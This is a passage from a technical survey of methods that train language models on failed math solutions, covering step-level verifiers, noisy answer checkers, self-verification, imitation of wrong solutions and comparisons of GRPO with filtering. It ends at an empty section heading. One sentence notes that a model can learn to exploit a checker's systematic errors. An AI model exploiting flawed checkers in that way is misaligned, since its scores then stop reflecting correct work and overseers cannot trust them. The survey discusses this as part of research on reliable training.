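A verifier can also learn from a label for each step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) gets these labels without human annotators by sampling eight continuations from each step. A hard label marks the step correct if any continuation reaches the known answer, while a soft label is the share that do. The verifier learns to predict the labels, and a solution's score is its lowest step score.

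With four continuations per step, 86% of the labels were accurate. When choosing from 256 solutions, the step-level verifier beat both majority voting and a verifier trained on whole-solution labels.

These labels measure the chance of reaching the correct answer, so they can be wrong about whether a step is correct. In the pencil problem, a solution that divides 18 pencils by the $2 price gets 9, and its continuations will probably end with 9 as the answer, so the senseless step is labeled "correct". Sound steps on hard problems can be labeled "incorrect", as in the search for pits.

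How much this matters depends on the test. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained four verifiers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on labels from different sources. The table gives their average best-of-8 accuracy on seven benchmarks and their F1 score on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracies on flawed and error-free solutions.

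| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best results at finding errors, with the least data, but this did not help the verifier choose answers. None of the four beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

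Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so it can penalise a verifier for rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step. On 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. A verifier that misses these errors can do well in best-of-8 but would be unreliable for judging whether reasoning is sound.

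Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and a language model gave the same location for the first error. A verifier trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the language model's labels.

With a larger filtered dataset, the 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 67.6% in best-of-8, 1.4 points above voting, and had an F1 of 73.5 at finding errors. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 69.3% in best-of-8, barely ahead of the 68.9% from a whole-solution verifier of the same size, but it was much better at finding errors, with an F1 of 78.3 against 38.9. Step labels therefore seem more useful for locating mistakes than for choosing among finished answers.

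Automatic labels are still a weakness. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatically generated step labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's method did better, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, which was trained with far more step-level supervision, had the best overall score.

A verifier's performance also depends on how it combines step scores. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or language-model judgements.

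### Wrong labels, old mistakes and too many candidates

A verifier also learns the checker's errors. Checkers sometimes reject correct answers, in addition to accepting flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) examined 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found 52 correct ones that a rule-based checker had rejected. In one case, the model wrote 0.028672 and the reference answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625.

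Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose the checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong solutions and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, regardless of what they contain. If a solution's true chance of being correct is P, the chance that its label says "correct" is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,P$$

If a checker randomly rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a verifier trained on its labels would learn to give a certainly correct solution 0.8 and a certainly wrong one 0.1. The ranking is unchanged, but the range of scores shrinks to 0.7, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the same factor scales the training signal in reinforcement learning, and that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. If a checker always rejects decimals, for instance, a verifier will learn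 to give them low scores, and its ranking will be wrong.

Failures also become outdated as the generator improves. In *Math-Shepherd*, after reinforcement learning made the generator stronger, the verifier trained on the earlier generator's solutions chose answers less accurately than majority voting. Collecting failures over several rounds, as V-STaR does, reduces this problem, but any further training of the generator can bring it back.

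Sampling more solutions can make the final choice worse. With Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Sampling more raises the chance of finding a correct solution, but also of finding a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. The chance of drawing at least one such solution is 10% with 100 solutions, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200.

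The problem also affected later verifiers. In *Math-Shepherd*, the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter verifiers declined as the number of candidates grew, but the accuracy of 70-billion-parameter verifiers did not. V-STaR stopped improving at around 16 candidates, and its lead over majority voting began to shrink slightly with more than 64.

Voting among the highest-scoring solutions can help, since a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly may appear in only one of them. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by voting among the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. Weighted voting did not help V-STaR.

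### Training a model to check its own answers

Recent work often trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) describes existing methods as typically combining the two tasks during reinforcement learning. The model's judgement can replace a checker when the answers are unknown. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model samples several solutions, decides which to accept and trains on those. Training on its own solutions without good selection could make the model worse, and stricter self-checking gave better training data.

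Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested training a model only to judge answers. At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a checker labels them as correct or incorrect. The model then sees a problem with one of its answers and is rewarded for correctly judging whether that answer is right, not for solving the problem. These runs use GRPO, as do the comparison runs that reward correct solutions.

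Half of the answers the model judges are correct and half are wrong. Otherwise, it could earn high rewards early in training by calling every answer wrong. The method discards problems for which every answer is wrong, so it uses failures only from problems the model can sometimes solve. It draws new samples at every step, so the failures reflect the current model.

The table compares the two kinds of training for Qwen2.5-Instruct models on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the average percentage correct on a single try, and length is the average number of tokens per solution.

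| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, training a model to judge answers worked about as well as training it to solve problems, and the model trained to judge wrote shorter solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training to judge did better on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

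Ordinary training, which teaches a model to solve problems, raised the smallest model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so matching it did not take a large gain. Training the model to judge instead raised accuracy to 55.2%, and adding its own verdicts to the vote raised it further to 56.4%. Adding verdicts improved the untrained model's accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered the accuracy of the model trained to solve problems.

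Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check them, but their evidence is mixed. They had each model judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's accuracy as a judge, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. For the largest model, training to solve raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to judge, which raised it to 69.5%.

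Learning to judge solutions also seems to help a model write them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the correct answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve problems.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. At every size, this was better than training only to solve problems, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Combining both tasks in each training step was less effective and reduced the largest model's average to 37.2%. Alternation requires extra computation, and the experiments cover only mathematics and fairly small models.

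### Learning to find the mistake

Training on right-or-wrong labels teaches a verifier to recognise a bad solution, but not to explain what is wrong with it. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions to fill this gap. A model that can't find a mistake unaided can often find it by comparing the failed solution with a correct one.

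Self-trained verification (STV) uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. Both receive a problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict and an explanation, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's on that text. Training also rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student verifies solutions without the reference.

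In the tests, a generator writes a solution and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on mathematics problems and science questions. The "hard" problems are those the model solved less than 20% of the time, and the "hardest" are those it never solved in initial sampling. The table gives the percentage solved, with dashes where the paper reports no exact figure.

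| | Math, hardest | Math, hard | Science, hardest | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| With an untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| With an STV verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

The gain is largest in science. STV roughly doubled accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems compared with an untrained verifier, but the model still failed nearly 95% of the time. Its lead over the larger Qwen3-32B comes partly from extra attempts, since Qwen3-32B answered only once.

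Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less. Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with the true labels to isolate the value of the explanations. On the hard mathematics problems, explanations from an untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over reporting only that the solution was wrong. STV explanations added another 3.2 points.

STV also reduced the problem of convincing mistakes. With an untrained verifier, scores rose each round while accuracy stayed flat, so the revisions made solutions more convincing without making them more correct. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the STV verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

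Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier in training a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the generator to revise its solutions using the verifier's explanations, and rewarded it when the final answer was correct. Its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning gave no improvement.

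In V-STaR, by contrast, using the verifier during training did not help. That verifier chose among solutions the checker had already accepted, whereas the STV verifier explained failures, which gave the generator another chance at problems it would otherwise have got wrong. The reward in STV still came from the known answer.

Most of the improvement on first attempts didn't require a specially trained verifier. Across both groups of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before this training. It rose to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own solutions without reference solutions, and to 31.2% with the STV verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism.

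## Failed solutions as text to imitate or repair

A model can also be trained to imitate failed solutions as it would correct ones, which makes them more probable. In several experiments this raised accuracy, occasionally by more than imitating correct solutions did, even though it might be expected to teach the model to make mistakes. Another approach is to add a correction to the failed solution, so that the model learns to notice or repair the mistake.

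### Imitating wrong solutions

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to generate solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics dataset, and discarded solutions longer than 8,192 tokens. It then fine-tuned one copy of each student model on about 3,600 solutions with correct answers and another copy on the same number with wrong answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The mathematics scores are averages over four benchmarks. The general reasoning scores are averages over MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects), MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options per question), and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

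| Student | Mathematics, correct solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General reasoning, correct solutions | General reasoning, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In mathematics, training on the wrong solutions helped most student models about as much as training on the correct ones. In general reasoning, every student scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on the wrong solutions than on the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, started at 44.5% and gained 7 points from the correct solutions and 22 from the wrong ones.

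Tian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the greater variety of wrong solutions. Correct solutions follow a few standard patterns, which a student model can copy without learning to reason, while mistakes take too many forms for any single shortcut to fit. Two observations support this account. The training loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of less overfitting, and students trained on wrong solutions had about 36% higher entropy while reasoning. These students also wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often, and on subjects outside their training data they were more likely to find a correct answer within several tries.

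### What the wrong solutions contained

An audit in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each wrong solution along with the reference answer and assigned the solution to one error category.

| Category | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation system | 2,599 | 2,024 |
| Logic | 195 | 4,116 |
| Understanding of the problem | 435 | 1,056 |
| Special cases, such as hallucination | 301 | 1,137 |
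| All others | 130 | 364 |
| Total | 3,660 | 8,697 |

The "evaluation system" category covers wrong reference answers and correct answers that the checker failed to parse, so 71% of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been correct. Gemini may have misclassified some of them, since it may label the reference answer wrong when a flawed solution is convincing. But with 71% of the solutions in one category, the set is poor evidence for a wide variety of mistakes, and the audit didn't measure the variety of the correct solutions for comparison.

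The MMLU column comes from a second experiment, in which the students trained on solutions to MMLU questions. About 77% of the wrong solutions contained real mistakes, so if mistakes caused the benefit, these solutions should have helped more than those in the first experiment, but they helped less. They raised mathematics scores by an average of 2 points more than correct solutions did, and the two largest students did no better with them than with correct ones. The two experiments covered different subjects, so this comparison is only suggestive.

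Overfitting doesn't explain the gap well either. If Qwen2.5-7B had gradually overfitted to the correct mathematics solutions, its MMLU-Pro score should have fallen during the 20 passes through the data. Instead, it rose slightly, from 30.3% after five passes to 32.7% at the end. The copy trained on wrong solutions had already reached 44.0% after five passes.

Answer format is a plausible alternative explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get at least 10%, so the score must depend heavily on giving answers in a form the checker can read. Training on correct mathematics solutions lowered the same model's MMLU score from 66.5% to 42.0%, while training on wrong ones lowered it only to 62.1%. The larger drop seems more likely to come from a learned habit of answering in the wrong form than from forgetting that much. Solutions with parsing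 errors presumably had more varied answer formats, which might have protected against this habit.

Solution length could matter too. Tian and colleagues matched the number of solutions in the two sets but don't mention matching them by problem or length, and wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, which take longer to solve. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares 1,000 unfiltered solutions with the 421 correct ones among them. Filtering reduced the standard deviation of solution length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300 because it mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. The 8,192-token limit in Tian and colleagues' experiment makes this difference smaller but does not eliminate it.

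### A second test without the gap

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. Of these solutions, 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were wrong. In mathematics, student models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and code, the two groups differed by about a point.

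Both experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on MMLU-Pro. After training on wrong solutions, it scored 53.7% in the first experiment and 48.7% in the second. After training on correct solutions, it scored 32.7% and 50.6%. The large gap in the first experiment therefore comes mostly from the low score after training on correct solutions, which suggests a problem with that dataset or training setup. Parsing errors should also be rarer with the whole-number answers in DAPO-Math-17k.

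The second experiment doesn't explain why wrong solutions work nearly as well as correct ones. Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to organise a long chain of reasoning. Many of the wrong solutions were almost right. In one, the teacher multiplies a long series of fractions in which nearly everything cancels, and its only mistake is to start at the second fraction. Training on wrong solutions did not make students memorise the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to them, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Larger students also improved about as much from training on problems they could already solve as from training on a random selection, so learning new facts can't explain much of the gain.

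Adding wrong solutions to the training data helped more when there were fewer correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% in mathematics when trained on only 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when trained on those plus five times as many wrong ones.

Correctness matters more in some tasks. In *Shape of Thought*, three student models trained on solutions to the Countdown number puzzle reached 34% to 38% accuracy when the solutions were correct but only 16% to 21% when they were wrong. A program can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, without a reference answer, so nearly all of those failures must have been real. Labels are less informative when false positives, which are correct answers with invalid reasoning, are common. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that they made up 31.6% of a model's correct answers to the hardest problems in a grade-school test.

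*Shape of Thought* also reports that a stronger model's wrong solutions can teach a student model more than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this partly to wording, because a student model learns more easily from text similar to its own, and having a model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results. Wording can't explain the gap that Tian and colleagues found, because the same teacher model generated both of their sets.

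These results are all weak evidence about self-training because another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the solutions. The earlier test with DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers has the same limitation.

### Giving more weight to slow learning

Tian and colleagues also propose a way to train on correct and wrong solutions together, called gain-based loss weighting (GLOW). It gives more weight to solutions that the student is learning slowly. If Δ is the drop in a solution's loss since the previous pass through the data, its weight is

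$$w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 12, a solution whose loss has stopped falling has a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 has a weight of 0.23. Every solution has a weight of 1 in the first pass.

With Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics data, GLOW averaged 55.2% accuracy in mathematics and 67.3% in general reasoning, compared with 52.7% and 65.6% for ordinary training on the same mixture. Its lead over training on wrong solutions alone was smaller, at 1.7 points in mathematics and 1.1 in general reasoning. GLOW's advantage over ordinary training remained after later reinforcement learning on GSM8K, when the GLOW model scored 76.5% on MMLU and the ordinary one 72.8%.

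In a check with the 3B student, the most heavily weighted solution in each training step was usually wrong, especially early on. But GLOW does not use the checker's label. Its gains show that concentrating on slowly learned text helps, and such text could be slow to learn because it is long or difficult rather than wrong.

### Corrections by a stronger model

Training a model to imitate a failed solution raises the probability of the mistake along with the rest of the solution. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) avoid this by putting the problem and the failed solution in the prompt and training the model to write only the correction. The model learns to identify the wrong step, explain the mistake and complete the solution correctly. For the pencil solution that ends in 3, the model would explain that the last step leaves out a subtraction,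 then subtract $3 from $12 to get $9.

Several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, produced the failed solutions. GPT-4 then wrote corrections, and the researchers kept those that reached the known answer, which gave 12,523 examples for GSM8K. The researchers judged that 46 of 50 sampled corrections found the wrong step and explained it reasonably.

Adding the corrections to a training set of ordinary solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.4% to 83.5%, although the model writes no corrections at test time. Some of that gain came from the extra training text, since training on the same number of tokens of ordinary solutions alone gave 82.1%. The remaining 1.4 points amount to about 18 test problems, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints, so the benefit is small and somewhat uncertain.

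Labeling failed solutions takes less work than correcting them. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) reports consistent gains from "mistake tuning", which fine-tunes a model on both correct and incorrect solutions. Tian and colleagues describe this as adding markers so that the model can tell the two apart.

### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether training can teach a model to correct itself in the middle of its own solution. They trained models from scratch on synthetic grade-school problems, with solutions that work out one quantity per step. Each training example pairs a problem with a solution that contains mistakes, each followed immediately by a marker for going back and then the right step. In each mistake, the solution starts on a quantity that can't be calculated yet, like working out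 the discount on a pencil before finding its full price.

The models did better the more mistakes their training solutions contained, up to the highest rate tested, where about half of the steps had a mistake. Accuracy on problems that needed 23 operations rose from 78% to about 94%, although the training problems had at most 15. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that trained on mistakes saw fewer problems.

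Training didn't need to exclude the mistakes from the loss, because the models rarely copied them. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and the training text starts with a mistake half the time. Each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable option still chooses correctly. This only works if the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. A model's own failures can be much more concentrated, like the three pencil solutions that all stop at the discount, and imitating those could reinforce the error.

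Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. A lightly fine-tuned detector was 99% accurate, but using it to discard bad steps and resample them raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Teaching correction to a model trained only on error-free solutions was also difficult. LoRA, a method that trains small add-on weights, did not improve accuracy significantly. Full fine-tuning worked, but needed about as much computation as the original training. LoRA's limited effect may help explain the small gains from GPT-4's corrections, since An and colleagues used a form of LoRA for their main results. When they later expanded their set of problems, full fine-tuning benefited much more than LoRA.

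The only outside help in these experiments was a program that generated the problems and mistakes. Ye and colleagues also tried a version that needs only correct solutions. This version takes a later step from the solution, inserts it too early as a fake mistake, and follows it with the right step. It worked nearly as well as using real mistakes, so the benefit may not require failed samples.

### Joining failed and correct attempts

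Deng and colleagues use sampled failures in a similar way. Their method, TrajFusion, joins one or more failed solutions and a correct one into a single text, with a short fixed comment after each failure to mark the change of approach. The input is the problem, and the output is the whole sequence, including the failures. The number of failures in the sequence is

$$k = \min(k_{\max},\; \alpha\, r\, u)$$

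rounded to a whole number, where r is the share of samples that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers, and α is a constant. In the pencil problem r is 0.75 and u is 3, so with α = 1 the sequence has two failures. The method starts with the most common wrong answers and takes the shortest solution for each. The model would learn to write a solution ending in 3, then one ending in 12, and finally the correct one ending in 9.

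Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated 16 samples for each problem. The table compares the average accuracy (%) of TrajFusion and filtering on six mathematics benchmarks. Both methods used the same problems and correct solutions.

| Student | Training examples | Filtering | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
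| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

TrajFusion also helped with long reasoning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.8% with TrajFusion and 36.7% with filtering.

The comparison is fair in its choice of problems, but the joined examples contain more text from the teacher. The experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that such text is useful even when it is wrong, particularly with little data, and TrajFusion's gains were larger with 15,000 examples than with 100,000. Another test avoided this weakness by keeping the average number of failures per example the same and changing only how the researchers chose them. LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the failures had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common wrong answer. Variety among failures therefore seems to help when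 a correct solution follows them.

TrajFusion doesn't need a stronger model to explain the mistakes, so it could in principle run on a model's own samples, although here a teacher wrote the samples. It needs at least one correct solution for each problem and drops problems that have none.

### Diagnosing near misses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Learn*, try to recover problems that have no correct sample. They alternate fine-tuning with GRPO on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama3.2-1B-Instruct. When every sample for a problem fails, they leave the problem out of GRPO and pick one failure to repair. They look for a near miss, judged by whether the solution has enough reasoning, clear steps and a readable final answer.

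A stronger model receives the problem, the known answer and the failed solution. It identifies the first wrong step, explains what is wrong and what knowledge is missing, and supplies a hint, the correct next step and a short new solution. This diagnosis becomes three training examples for the next round of fine-tuning:

- **Diagnosis:** from the problem and the failed solution, the small model learns to identify and explain the first mistake.
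- **Repair:** from the sound opening steps, the wrong step and the hint, it learns to write the correct next step.
- **New solution:** from the problem alone, it learns to write the short solution.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks of mathematics and logic.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on all problems | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Leaving out problems with no correct sample | 44.2 | 41.7 |
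| Also training on the repaired failures | 45.3 | 43.0 |

Leaving the problems out helped more than repairing their failures, which added 1.1 and 1.4 points. Removing the problems probably helped by making room in each batch for others with mixed results.

These failures came from the model being trained, unlike those in the imitation experiments. But the method needs a stronger model for every repair, and the third kind of example is ordinary distillation, which doesn't require a failed solution. He and colleagues do not test the three kinds separately, so the diagnoses and repairs may account for only part of the modest gain.

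## How much failures add over filtering

Filtering is simple and needs little computation, so failures are worth using only if they improve results over good filtering. In the most careful comparisons, failures add little to accuracy on a single try and more to accuracy over many tries.

### Better filtering closes most of the gap

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. In each round, a model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The researchers tuned every method separately.

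They tested ordinary filtering and a version with two additions from PPO, importance-sampling weights on each token and clipping.

Xiong and colleagues also tested Reinforce-Rej, which is REINFORCE but drops problems whose four samples are all correct or all wrong. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 tries per problem. They left out AIME 2024 because results on its 30 problems were too noisy.

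| Method | What it does with failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtering | Discards them | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtering with weights and clipping | Discards them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs them with correct solutions | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Penalises all of them | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Penalises them | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Penalises them unless all four samples fail | 56.3 | 28.4 |
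| Reinforce-Rej | Penalises them unless all four samples fail | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat ordinary filtering by 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 2.5 on the Llama model. Adding weights and clipping to filtering reduced that lead to 0.2 and 0.8 points. The improved filtering achieved 99% of GRPO's gain over the untrained model on Qwen and 95% on Llama, compared with the 80% attributed to correct samples in the NFT experiments. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen model scored higher with improved filtering (43.3%) than with GRPO (42.2%).

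Filtering improved only with clipping. Adding the weights without clipping made it perform worse than adding neither. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a few very large ratios made training unstable.

GRPO's small remaining lead may come at least partly from its greater emphasis on hard problems rather than from the failures. When only one of four solutions is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 1.73, but when three are correct, it gives each a weight of 0.58. Improved filtering starts with a weight of 1 for every correct solution.

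Using failures sometimes gave worse results than filtering them out. Iterative DPO scored 3.5 points below ordinary filtering on the Qwen model, and REINFORCE scored 1.7 points below it on Llama. Iterative RPO beat filtering on GSM8K by 7.9 points in one round, but its loss also included a likelihood term. Xiong and colleagues suggest that labels based only on the final answer may be too coarse for penalties to work well.

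The length of training also matters. Models learned faster with improved filtering than with GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then progress under filtering slowed and GRPO overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under filtering. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, since a model that keeps writing similar solutions discovers fewer new ones.

Training can also preserve variety without using failed samples. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit for the Llama model from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy stayed steadier and filtering reached better results late in training. The higher limit lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens in correct solutions further.

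### When every sample is wrong

REINFORCE did worse than GRPO on both models. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Leaving out problems whose samples were all wrong raised training accuracy the most. Leaving out problems whose samples were all correct made little difference, as did dividing by the standard deviation.

On hard problems, all four samples are often wrong. REINFORCE then gives each one a weight of −1, with no correct sample to make more likely. Each penalty mainly raises the probability of answers that are already likely, and on a hard problem most of those are also wrong. Four samples are too few for these effects to cancel out.

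One result from the same experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward should also remove the effect of problems where every sample is wrong, as it does in GRPO. But REINFORCE with this subtraction moved further from the starting model without improving training accuracy. Leaving problems out may also help in some other way, perhaps by changing the size of the updates. The ablation covers one small model and measures accuracy on training problems, so it is moderate evidence for discarding these failures.

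*Don't Waste Mistakes* reports gains from training on problems where every sampled answer is wrong, using penalties that depend on the model's confidence. The harm from failed samples may come from penalising them all equally.

### Training on only one kind of sample

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its failures gave about the same single-try accuracy as training it only on its correct solutions. The table gives their full results as pass@1 and pass@256 in percent, which help separate the effect of failures on accuracy from their effect on variety.

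| | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC 2023, 1 try | AMC 2023, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

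The closest test of adding failures to filtering compares GRPO with training on correct samples only. Averaged over the three benchmarks, both scored 49.4% on a single try, but GRPO was 5.3 points ahead with 256 tries. The single-try tie agrees with the results of Xiong and colleagues, who measured accuracy on a single try and found a tiny gap between GRPO and improved filtering.

Training on failures mostly preserved variety the model already had. With 256 tries per problem (pass@256), the model trained only on failures matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC 2023. On AIME 2025, it solved 16 of 30 problems (53.3%) and the untrained model solved 14 (46.7%), a difference of only two problems. Training only on correct solutions had a larger effect, lowering pass@256 on all three benchmarks.

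Weighted REINFORCE trains on both correct and failed samples but gives correct ones a tenth of their usual weight. It had the best single-try accuracy on MATH and kept nearly all of the untrained model's variety. Training only on failures made the model worse after hundreds of updates, but Weighted REINFORCE avoided this. So correct samples still seem necessary in a long run, even if they need little weight.

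Failures helped more with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained in its non-thinking mode. Training on correct samples alone did not improve it, but training on failures alone raised its single-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9%. Rewarding correct samples may have reinforced the model's usual style of answering, while penalising failures let it move towards a better style it had already learned. This is a special case, because few models have an unused stronger mode.

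Zhu and colleagues succeeded in training on failures alone without leaving out problems that had no correct samples. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that such problems do harm. A likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues' model had fewer of them. Before training, it solved 88.4% of the MATH test problems at least once in eight tries, so only about 12% would have had no correct sample. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model, before training, solved 5.5% of OlympiadBench on a single try, and Numina-Math, which they used for training, includes olympiad problems. The two experiments also used different model families, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong in mathematics before this kind of training.

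### A teacher's correction at every token

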